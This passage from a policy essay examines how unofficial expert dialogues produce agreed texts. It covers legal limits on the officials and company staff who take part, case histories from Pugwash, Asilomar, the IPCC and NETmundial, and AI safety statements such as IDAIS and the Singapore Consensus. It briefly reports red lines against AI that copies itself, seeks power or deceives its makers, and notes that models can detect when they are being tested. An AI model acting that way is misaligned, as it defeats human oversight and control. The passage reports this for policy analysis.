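The Act still permits some agreed texts. A private institute can bring the same 22 people together, collect their signatures on a recommendation and send it to the agency, because the Act does not cover committees created by non-federal organizations unless the executive branch actually manages or controls them. A trade association can present a position its members have already worked out. An agency may also help companies develop guidance for themselves, so it could host a meeting where AI developers agree on their own testing standard, if competition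 law allows it.

A recent climate science case shows how an agency can get this wrong. Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists, who produced a joint report questioning the severity of global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Two advocacy groups sued. The government argued that the scientists had met to exchange facts or information, but Judge William Young rejected that argument in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported. The court found that the group had given the department "advice and recommendations" on policy, according to *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law*, a statement by the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs.

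Participants also lost privacy through the litigation. The court ordered the government to disclose the names of the federal employees who had reviewed and commented on the report, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. In its January 2026 judgment, the court found that the government had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information by releasing records.

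The scientists had called their report a critical review of climate impacts, so an agency cannot rely on calling a joint product "findings". An options paper that outsiders write together for an agency could raise the same problem, even if it recommends nothing. It is safer for agency staff to write the paper and attribute each view to the person who holds it, or for a private institute to run the exercise. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts small groups of experts that do not involve "regular meetings and collective recommendations". This leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers a group that meets every month but never agrees on anything.

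### British and Chinese participants

British rules rely more on the judgement of each department. The Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to get approval before making public statements that might disclose official information or draw on their official experience. A British official who knows about AI testing through her job would need permission to sign a public statement on it, even as an individual. The code also restricts what senior civil servants may say in public on matters of national political controversy. An organizer can learn little from the published rules about how a department will treat a closed workshop, so it is best to ask the department.

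The British government also distinguishes treaties from memorandums of understanding, which it regards as non-binding and words differently, for example by using "will" instead of "shall". It must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratification. It has no such general duty for memorandums, so a non-binding AI text usually receives less scrutiny from Parliament than its American equivalent may receive from Congress.

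There is less evidence on Chinese participants. China's Civil Servant Law bars officials from revealing state secrets or "work secrets" (a wider category of internal information) and from making statements that harm the reputation of the state or the Communist Party. A 1990 law lets a ministry decide on agreements within its own field, in some cases after consulting the foreign ministry, but important matters go to the State Council, China's cabinet. Neither law sets out how a university decides whether a scholar may sign a foreign statement.

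The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops advanced models and receives money from the central and Beijing governments. Guest and colleagues cite it as an example of the Chinese government's close involvement in AI. A researcher there resembles an academic, a company engineer and an official in some ways. An organizer should ask her privately what approval she needs, since an organizer can't tell from her job title. The same applies to some Western academics who work part-time for a company or advise a ministry.

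### Company employees

Company engineers may be freer than officials to give opinions on policy, but less free to describe their work. Their contracts usually forbid them to disclose confidential information, and the Chatham House Rule doesn't lift this restriction, because telling other participants is already a disclosure. Guest and Williams note that developers may hesitate to send employees who could reveal what the company has achieved internally.

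American, EU and British competition laws prohibit certain agreements between rivals that restrict competition, and even an informal understanding at a workshop can violate them. Suppose engineers authorized by three leading developers agree that none of their companies will release a model with less than eight weeks of testing. Their motive is safety, but the agreement also limits how quickly the companies can compete, so lawyers should review such a plan before anyone agrees to it. In the United States, a statement asking the government to require eight weeks of testing carries much less legal risk. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, from Supreme Court decisions of 1961 and 1965, antitrust law generally does not punish joint efforts to persuade the government, even if the companies would gain from weaker competition.

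For company employees, an input design can be riskier than signing such a statement. Rivals can also break competition law by exchanging sensitive information, such as costs or planned release dates, and a detailed comparison of testing methods may reveal such information. The organizer can ask each company to send its figures to a neutral analyst, who shows the group only averages that don't reveal any company's position.

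Export controls can restrict the same discussion. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. Published information is generally exempt, but sharing information with thirty people in a closed room does not count as publishing it. The engineer can safely explain a testing method from a public paper, but he may need a licence to discuss unpublished technical details, depending on the technology and the other participants' nationalities. Guest and Williams suggest discussing technical subjects that add little to a model's abilities, such as ways to detect when an AI system is behaving abnormally.

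### Five participants and four outputs

Suppose a private institute runs the testing workshop, foreign participants attend, and five of the people invited are American. The scientist among them works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency where the government set up its AI safety institute. The table shows how the rules apply to each person, and follows ordinary diplomatic and corporate practice where the rules don't cover something.

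| Participant | Rapporteur's note without names | Options paper by the institute | Statement signed by individuals | Declaration negotiated by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | Can contribute within her instructions | Can explain American policy and comment on feasibility, but should not rank the options without clearance | Seldom; she needs approval, and readers may take her view as official | Can negotiate under instructions and accept a text once her government clears it |
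| Regulator | Can contribute if he protects company secrets and does not prejudge pending decisions | Can describe the costs and legal limits of each option | Only with his agency's permission, and preferably not on a rule it is considering | Can join the delegation as an adviser |
| Safety-institute scientist | Can contribute technical knowledge that is not restricted | Can supply research results; policy advice needs more clearance | Can sign in her own time after notice and review, with a disclaimer where needed | Can advise the delegation but cannot commit the government |
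| Company employee | Can contribute within confidentiality, competition and export rules | Can supply data that his company has cleared | Can sign for himself if his employer's rules allow it | Cannot join as a party; his company can make a separate undertaking |
| Independent academic | Can contribute freely, apart from export controls and private duties of confidence | Can help write it and argue for any option | Can sign freely | Can take part only if a government or the host invites her, and cannot commit a state |

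All five can contribute to an options paper, though the officials and the engineer have to prepare. The statement's signatories will mostly be academics. If 15 of the 30 participants sign, a minister cannot tell whether the others disagreed or lacked permission. The institute could publish the number who said their employment prevented them from signing, without naming them. That figure would help explain the missing signatures, but it would not show what those people thought of the text.

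### How far personal capacity helps

Taking part in a personal capacity removes some of these obstacles, but many remain under the Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), an order that covers the scientist's agency. The order concerns communications likely to reach a broad public, so it probably does not cover her remarks to a closed workshop of thirty people. If she publishes a statement about AI testing, however, she has to give notice and submit the text, which her agency may take up to 14 days to review. The statement must carry a disclaimer if readers could reasonably mistake it for the department's view.

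She also may not prepare the statement during working hours or with government resources. If her agency pays for the trip and counts the workshop as work, she will struggle to argue that a statement she signs there is unofficial. If the group changes the wording on the last day, she will be asked to sign a version her agency has not reviewed. The organizer should therefore finalize the text at least two weeks before collecting signatures.

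The Department of Commerce gives its researchers more freedom to communicate about their research than about policy. A researcher's agency must approve written material about her research, but it cannot refuse because of the policy implications. If she adds that governments should require eight weeks of testing, the material loses this protection because it includes a matter of policy. A dialogue designed to provide input to government decisions can keep her research separate from policy by asking her for results and leaving the policy options to others.

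However, a disclaimer cannot control what outsiders believe. If the head of a national AI institute signs a statement, newspapers will print her title, and other governments may assume that her government approved. They have some reason to, because a senior official's claim to speak only for herself becomes less believable the more often officials use unofficial talks to test their governments' ideas.

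Rank also matters in law. Under the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their states in treaty-making by virtue of their office. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, had given a Danish diplomat in 1919. Ihlen spoke as a minister, so the case does not establish whether Norway would have been bound if he had called his words personal. Documented cases in which a government had to answer for remarks an official had labelled personal are hard to find, and it is not known how often this happens.

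The label is most believable when a mid-level expert speaks in a closed meeting and least believable when an agency head signs a public text. An organizer who wants frank discussion may do better to invite the deputy who runs the tests than the director, though the deputy will find it harder to get the minister's attention afterwards.

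## Case histories: scientists, climate and the internet

Scientists and governments had tried most of these arrangements long before the first dialogues on AI safety. Four well-documented examples differ in who took part, in what capacity, and in who had to approve the result. Two brought scientists together, in one scientists write and governments approve, and one is open to almost anybody.

### Pugwash: private talks, few official statements

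In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear weapons, signed by Albert Einstein and nine other scientists. They called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Twenty-two people from ten countries did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have continued since.

The first Pugwash conference ended with a statement "unanimously adopted" by the scientists it named (Pugwash, 1957). The third, in Austria in 1958, issued a longer one, the Vienna Declaration, which took several drafts and set out the organization's aims in seven sections. But the conferences existed mainly for private discussion. According to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, a small Continuing Committee usually chose whom to invite, participants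 attended as individuals, and the organizers published key findings and broad recommendations afterwards. The committee also insisted on the Chatham House Rule. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who served as secretary general until 1973, described the participants as "representing nobody but ourselves".

That left open who could speak for Pugwash. Pugwash (1979) explained in its newsletter that reports of meetings give the views of the people who attended, and that only the governing Council or its Executive Committee issues official statements. In March 1979, for example, 24 scientists from 15 countries met in Baden, Austria, to discuss disarmament and economic development. They drafted a report, and the Executive Committee, which met in Baden straight afterwards, made minor changes and sent it to a United Nations conference as a Pugwash statement. Its bold ideas included a tax on military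 spending in every country. The 24 scientists did not have to sign the final version, but the newsletter printed their names and addresses.

Taking part in a personal capacity meant different things on the two sides of the Cold War. Soviet-bloc governments chose participants they considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Western participants could criticize their governments openly, but officials in Washington and London often distrusted them. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, use the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's phrase "paradox of state strength" to describe how Soviet scientists had less freedom to dissent but could reach people in power more easily. The Asian security forums faced the same dilemma between autonomy and access, but here each side was short of a different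 one. The Western organizers knew that their Soviet colleagues answered to Moscow and guarded against manipulation, but they also valued the connection because it gave them a channel to the Soviet leadership.

Western governments became interested for much the same reason. From the early 1960s, people close to them attended the conferences, including Henry Kissinger and the American science adviser Jerome Wiesner. But Guest and colleagues note that the Johnson administration avoided Pugwash because it feared critics would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

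Historians disagree about how much the meetings achieved. Pugwash's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, credits them with helping to prepare at least six arms control agreements, from the partial test ban of 1963 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The most detailed claims concern the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. American scientists had argued to Soviet colleagues that such defences were dangerous because each side would respond to the other's by building more missiles. According to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*, two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that the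 meetings probably had an effect, because Soviet participants changed their minds and then talked to policymakers. Kubbig (1998) used records that earlier researchers had not examined systematically, and found evidence of both Pugwash's importance as a forum and its limits.

Kraft and colleagues make the weaker claim that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly. Proof is hard to find, partly because of the confidentiality that helped people speak. The leaders preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and the committee's minutes are often little more than a list of agenda items. Many government files on nuclear weapons also remain classified. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds the organization's complicated structure to the obstacles.

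The formal statements are easier to trace, and their record is mixed. In 1979 some correspondents complained to the newsletter that such statements disappeared in the flood of paper at UN conferences. The editor, Martin Kaplan, replied that decision-makers listened "sometimes". He pointed out that a group of developing countries had included many recommendations from a Pugwash text on scientific cooperation in its draft programme for the coming UN conference. But governments were still negotiating that draft and could still have removed the recommendations.

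Nobody can know whether the two governments would have signed the ABM Treaty without Pugwash. The case also provides little evidence about company employees, because the scientists at Pugwash had state secrets to protect but did not work for firms competing to sell the technology under discussion.

### Asilomar: an agreement in four days

In 1974 a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They worried that a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records that the committee also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975.

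Guest and colleagues counted 86 participants at Asilomar from American institutions and 53 from elsewhere. Only 12 came from countries that were not American allies, including five from the Soviet Union. Most participants were scientists, many of whom used the technique or hoped to, and they did not represent governments. The organizers also invited journalists. Berg later said their presence protected the conclusions from the suspicion that scientists had settled the matter in secret. The participants reached agreement without the confidentiality that Pugwash's leaders considered essential, though they had much less to fear from being quoted than Pugwash's participants did.

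Working groups prepared proposals on different kinds of experiment, and the five organizers used them to draft the statement during the last night. The participants debated the draft the next morning and voted by show of hands, with a large majority in favor and only a handful opposed. Some critics thought the dangers too speculative to justify detailed rules, and some feared that governments would turn provisional advice into rigid law. The published statement did not name the dissenters or print their objections. That kept the text short, but an official could not learn from it what the objections were.

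The statement matched precautions to risk. Scientists could resume most experiments with suitable containment but would put off the most dangerous ones. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, or biological, such as a microbe that could not survive outside the laboratory. Berg thought the discussions of these measures interested the scientists most and kept them engaged in the whole conference.

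Such a scale probably made agreement easier, because a participant who considered one experiment harmless could argue for a lower level of containment without rejecting the whole scheme. The voluntary pause also helped. If the meeting had failed, scientists would have faced pressure to continue the pause, and governments might have written rules without them. Delay benefits the least enthusiastic party in most negotiations, but at Asilomar it hurt the people who most wanted to get back to work. An AI dialogue would seldom have this advantage, because developers can usually continue as before if talks fail.

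In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, as Berg's group had asked. The committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the statement as interim guidance. The NIH did not issue detailed guidelines until June 1976. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, these were modeled on the Asilomar text. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants. Guest and colleagues report that similar organizations in other countries also adopted the Asilomar recommendations.

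Asilomar is therefore the clearest example here of an agreed text that became an input to a government decision. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. A funder with power over laboratories was waiting for advice, and many of the people who would have to follow the rules were in the room. Commercial pressure was also slight. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the techniques had "as yet" no practical application. By contrast, the most advanced AI models already earn their developers large sums.

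The organizers also narrowed the subject to laboratory safety, largely setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This helped them finish in four days, but critics have since objected that scientists chose the questions and then regulated themselves. It is also unclear from this case how much harm the rules prevented. The epidemics that some scientists feared never came, perhaps because the precautions worked or because the danger was small.

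### The IPCC: scientists write, governments approve

At the IPCC, the climate panel that Victor criticized for oblique language, scientists write long reports that assess published research. Governments then approve a short "summary for policymakers" line by line, with the scientists present to check that each change agrees with the full report. The scientists take part as experts, while the government delegates act in an official capacity and follow instructions. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014), more than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries worked for six years on the assessment that the panel completed that year.

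Approval needs consensus, so a few determined governments can hold up a sentence. One of the best-documented disputes took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments considered the summary of a report on reducing emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records more than 605 participants, including representatives of 107 governments. Delegates and lead authors argued over the section on international cooperation into the early hours of 12 April and cut it to about half a page.

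The final sentence on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries, states that the protocol "offers lessons" on participation, implementation, flexibility mechanisms and environmental effectiveness. The lessons themselves were lost, so a minister could not learn from the sentence whether the treaty had worked.

Five days later, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's coordinating lead authors, sent a letter of complaint to the working group's three co-chairs. He published it in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*. He wrote that governments had sometimes insisted on changes "on purely political, as opposed to scientific bases" (quoted in Carbon Brief, a climate news site), and he thought this had in some cases damaged the summary's scientific integrity. The complaint fits Underdal's law, since the surviving text was what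 the most reluctant governments would accept.

Governments also objected to other parts of the summary. Newspapers reported that developing countries opposed graphs of greenhouse gas emission trends because they thought rich countries would use them to shift responsibility for climate change. According to The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*, the graphs were cut from the summary but stayed in the full report.

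The co-chairs' reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), called Stavins's questions "relevant and important". The usual defence of the procedure is that once a government has accepted a sentence on the causes of warming, it cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign academics. Across eight summaries from the assessments completed in 2007 and 2014, government review and approval made the text longer overall. This counts against the idea that governments only cut, but it does not refute Stavins, because longer text may be clearer or merely more qualified.

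Governments' ownership of the findings is harder to measure than the deletion of a graph. There is no second IPCC that skips government approval, so nobody can compare how governments treat approved and unapproved findings. Many governments have also approved strong statements about climate risk and then missed their own emissions goals. Guest and colleagues left the IPCC out of their cases because it involves far more people than the dialogues they had in mind and tries less directly to influence policy.

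Smaller dialogues could copy the practice of keeping the full report available, which lets anyone compare it with the summary and see which findings governments would not endorse. The institute in the testing example could publish its long comparison of methods under its own name, then ask the four governments to approve a two-page summary. Officials would get the detail even if the approved summary was vague. An organizer who does not need government endorsement can skip approval, as in the International AI Safety Report, whose expert authors control the text.

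### The Internet Governance Forum and NETmundial

A UN summit in Tunis in 2005 created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), partly as a compromise. Some governments wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee the internet's basic infrastructure, while others wanted to leave existing arrangements alone. They settled on an annual meeting where governments, companies, engineers, academics and campaign groups could discuss policy. The summit defined it as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". The forum's mandate allows it to make recommendations "where appropriate", but participants have not negotiated texts as delegates to a treaty conference would. It usually produces session reports and a chair's summary.

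Anyone with an interest can take part in the Internet Governance Forum, and officials have nothing to sign. This design has long drawn complaints that the forum produces too little. Kleinwächter (2014), in *Internet Governance Forum*, recalled that people first dismissed it as a new "UN Talking Shop", though he thought it had since become a respectable place for discussing internet policy. Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Internet Governance Forum Sees New Challengers* (2014) noted that a working group of a UN commission had already reported on ways to improve it. The forum's second five-year mandate was about to end, and supporters had to show that it was worth keeping.

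By then they could also compare the IGF with a rival, NETmundial, a global meeting held in São Paulo in April 2014. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, had agreed to hold it with the head of ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance in 2013. Unlike the IGF, NETmundial set out to produce an agreed text.

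The organizers had less than six months. RIPE NCC's *NETmundial Concludes with Multistakeholder Statement* reports that more than 180 individuals and organizations sent contributions, and that participants then discussed the text for two days. The meeting produced an eight-page, non-binding statement containing principles and a roadmap for future work. Supporters liked how the statement was produced. Internet Policy Review's *World internet cup in Brazil* quotes the campaigner Jeremy Malcolm, who thought the most important outcome "wasn't in the text". He argued that lobbyists had influenced the wording, but had done so in public, while trade negotiators worked in private.

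The organizers sought rough consensus on the statement, meaning broad agreement without unanimity. Ermert (2014), in *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than “Rough Consensus”*, reports that Russia, Cuba, India and the civil society group did not agree to it. *Extracting lessons from NETmundial*, by APC, a network of campaign groups, treats the text as adopted by consensus, with dissent from the same three governments and from some civil society participants rather than the whole group. Rough consensus let the organizers issue a statement that a unanimity requirement would have blocked, and readers could still find out who objected.

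The content disappointed many people. Surveillance and network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, were among the most contentious subjects. CircleID's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement Concludes Act One of 2014* (2014) judged that the text fell short of the "Magna Carta for the Internet" that Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, had called for. The Indian Centre for Internet & Society was harsher, saying that businesses could celebrate the document because it was harmless and that governments were relieved it did not upset the status quo. It also questioned the claim to global participation, since Tunisia's was the only submission from an African government. Opening a consultation to everyone does not bring in people who lack the time, money or staff to respond.

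Participants at NETmundial in São Paulo agreed that the IGF needed strengthening, and comparison between the two meetings put pressure on the forum to produce something more concrete. According to the Internet Society's *IGF 2014 Takes Action* (2014), new "best practice" groups presented five draft documents at the forum's next meeting, in Istanbul, on subjects such as computer emergency teams and protecting children online. The chair's summary also became more substantial. Participants asked the UN to renew the forum's mandate, and the General Assembly extended it by ten years in 2015 and made the forum permanent in 2025.

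These reforms moved the IGF closer to an options paper or a handbook, without turning it into a negotiation. But its survival is weak evidence of influence. Governments may have kept it because they found it useful, or because a meeting that binds nobody is easy to continue. Few people have traced a particular national policy to a conversation there, and the forum's size makes this difficult. NETmundial is also limited as evidence, because it responded to an unusual scandal and had a president as host. Another organizer could not count on the same attention.

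### Comparing influence, content and breadth

| Case | Influence on decisions | Content | Breadth of participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | Plausible for the ABM Treaty, but hard to prove | Broad public recommendations; more detailed private discussion | Invited scientists from both sides of the Cold War |
| Asilomar | Clear, because the NIH used the text | Specific precautions for types of experiment | 139 people, nearly all from the United States and its allies |
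| IPCC | Governments accept the findings; the effect on their policies is uncertain | Detailed report, with a weaker summary on disputed subjects | Authors from 85 countries and delegates from 107 governments |
| IGF | Little that anyone has traced | Reports and summaries, without a negotiated text | Open to nearly all interested groups |
| NETmundial | Added to pressure for reform of the IGF | General principles that avoided some hard choices | Open, but with little African participation |

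Asilomar, the narrowest of these meetings, had the clearest influence. Its participants shared a profession and a technical problem, and an identifiable body was ready to use their answer. The text they agreed on worked because it was specific enough for that body to apply. Agreement on a text does not by itself explain Asilomar's success, since NETmundial's far more varied participants also agreed on one, but it contained general principles that no single body had to put into practice.

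Wider participation did not always produce less detailed texts. The IPCC involves more governments than Asilomar had scientists from outside the United States, yet its full reports are far more detailed than the Asilomar statement because experts write the detail before governments negotiate the summary. This process is slow, and a six-year cycle would not help an official who has to decide this year how to test AI models.

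The comparison also favours texts, because private conversations leave fewer records. Pugwash could have had more influence than Asilomar but left less evidence of it.

A larger problem is that people remember Pugwash and Asilomar, and researchers choose them as cases, because they seem to have succeeded. Historians rarely study meetings that achieved nothing. A commenter on the ABM case study described Pugwash as the natural choice for someone "looking for big wins". Guest and colleagues say they found their cases through a non-systematic search for events similar to AI safety dialogues.

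If organizers held 100 unofficial dialogues, 90 of them confidential, and ten affected policy for reasons unrelated to confidentiality, about nine of those ten would have been confidential. Someone who studied only the ten successes might conclude that confidentiality caused them, although it was just as common among the failures. Researchers could make the same mistake about technical agendas, eminent participants or agreed statements. To avoid it, they would need to study every dialogue that a funder or institute supported over some period, including forgotten ones.

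## The record of texts agreed by experts on AI

Experts who represent no government can agree on a text far more quickly than governments can, and they have done so repeatedly on AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought more than 100 researchers, company staff and other guests to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Participants revised a list of draft principles in small groups and then recorded which ones they supported. The institute kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants accepted. If it had required everyone in such a large group to agree, it would probably have lost most of them.

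The 23 Asilomar AI Principles are broad. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but it doesn't specify which standards or who would check. In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution endorsing the principles by name. Expert texts rarely get such clear official recognition, but the resolution gave developers no new duties.

In April 2026 another conference at Asilomar, on AI in nuclear and biological security, produced principles in a different way. The conference secretariat adopted them after "deliberations among more than 100 experts", according to *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Because the secretariat took responsibility for the text, it is closer to a chair's summary than to a signed statement, though a hurried reader could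 take it for the agreed view of all the experts.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring scientists from China and the West together to discuss extreme risks from AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in 2023, and the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs it. Five meetings had taken place by April 2026, and each ended with a statement.

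| Meeting | Main subject | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Research and regulation, just before the Bletchley summit | Developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety; any system that crosses a red line is subject to immediate shutdown |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Nobody develops AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
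| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | States prepare together for emergencies, developers show that powerful models are safe before deploying them, and researchers find ways to verify such claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Developers test and monitor their models, states agree on red lines they can verify, and researchers design systems that are safe from the start |
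| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Governments protect critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to test models and make screening of orders for synthetic DNA mandatory |

The Oxford signers started the series with precise demands as well as general concern. Wasil and Durgin's (2024) collection of public statements, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, reproduces both the spending figure and the call to shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line. But the signers had not yet settled where the red lines were, and other passages were looser. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley, includes a call for "an international coordination process for advanced AI", which could mean anything from a treaty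 to a yearly meeting.

One of the red lines the Beijing signers defined, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, is that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A regulator would still need to know how much approval is enough. Readers might disagree, for example, about whether a single signature at the start of a long automated research project would suffice.

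Twenty people signed at Oxford, 25 in Beijing and 33 in Venice, and academics were the largest group each time. The Beijing signers included the chief executives of two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu and RealAI, and the head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice, is the only employee of a leading American developer among the 47 people who signed at least one of the three statements. A few officials also signed, including Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in Venice.

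The scientists usually draft first and meet policymakers afterwards. In Beijing they spent the first day on discussion and drafting, and presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The organizers say the officials were enthusiastic. FAR.AI, the research organization that then housed the Safe AI Forum, describes a similar order in Venice in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Participants developed the statement in the first half of the event, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. This order prevents a cautious official from weakening the draft, but it also means that officials hear the demands too late to explain which ones their governments could carry out.

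There are two versions of the Venice text. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says funding for independent safety research should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, written for the magazine of the institute that hosted the meeting, sets the target at a third. The two also differ on the safety case, the argument a developer would submit before deploying a powerful model. One version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, and the other requires a transparent demonstration that the probability of harm is low. It is unclear which wording came first. A minister who wanted to act on the funding target would need to know which version the scientists signed.

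The London meeting produced the most detailed statement. Participants drafted and signed it over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delayed release, though they did not propose the levels themselves. They wanted these levels put into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

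Translation caused some differences between the signed texts. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from the institute that Zhang founded, contains the English statement and the official Chinese translation. The English version refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, and the Chinese version to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The definitions of "non-state actors" also differ. The English one covers criminal groups, individuals and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorization. A private contractor who hacks on a government's orders could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one, a difference that treaty negotiators would have to resolve.

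The demands have become more detailed since 2023, but not steadily more ambitious. The Venice signers wanted an international body that could eventually help enforce safety rules, for instance by making access to markets depend on compliance. The London signers proposed no such body and asked the leading AI countries to test models at home and cooperate on narrower tasks, such as sharing signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks. These requests are close to the parallel action that Sheehan recommends, since a government could begin most of them alone.

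### The Singapore Consensus

The Singaporean government picked technical safety research, a subject on which agreement is easier. In April 2025 it hosted a conference to identify research that is "broadly agreed to be valuable", in the words of the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials. The consensus text covers three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment.

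Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can still agree that better tests would be useful, and a company can agree without changing its release plans. But agreement on research is less useful to an official, because a long list of valuable subjects does not help a funder decide which project to drop when money is short.

The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), followed a two-day meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It added a fourth area, the resilience of society, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A new companion report on AI agents, which are systems that act on their own, sets out ten principles, including giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it. Leading developers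 supplied information about their own practices, so the companion report covers what companies do now as well as what researchers should study.

Many more officials and company staff took part than at the IDAIS meetings. The 2026 contributors include people from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety or security institutes, the EU AI Office and an Indian ministry, but nobody from the American government. Others work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

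A contributor commits to less than a signer does. Under a disclaimer, contributors express views "in their individual capacities" that do not necessarily reflect those of their organizations. A name on the list shows that someone took part and was willing to be named publicly, but not that they accept every priority or that their employer will fund any of them. This arrangement probably explains why so many officials and engineers could appear, but it also makes the word "consensus" in the title hard to interpret. Casper and Mindermann's team reports "a high level of expert agreement" in the executive summary but gives no figures there, such as how many contributors supported each item.

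The text describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but the 2026 edition has a section that sorts the research priorities by policy problem, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, mental health and models that anyone can download. This section is the edition's most useful addition for officials because it sometimes identifies what is holding progress back. On sexual images of children, for example, it describes the science as fairly mature and lists the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, slow adoption and safeguards that users can remove. A ministry with that problem would do better to promote standards than to pay for more basic research. On loss of control, by contrast, researchers still lack tests that work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

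The section gives an official a reasonable first list of questions to ask, and the official can use it without accepting the signers' views on whether AI threatens humanity. It is not an options paper, because it does not compare the costs of different measures or name the bodies that should carry them out.

### A "Consensus Agreement" after private talks

The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy had held eight rounds by October 2025. Former officials, academics and people from industry talk off the record and then publish joint recommendations under the title "Consensus Agreement". The "two sides" in the text are unofficial delegations, although the title suggests a deal between governments. The delegates' names are also public, but the argument behind their recommendations stays private.

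The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2024) recommends that China consider establishing an AI safety institute and that both governments continue their official talks on AI. The delegates also wanted official negotiators to consider a complete ban on the two countries planting malware in each other's critical digital infrastructure. They preferred a complete ban to a limit because experience with nuclear weapons suggested that a complete ban is easier to verify.

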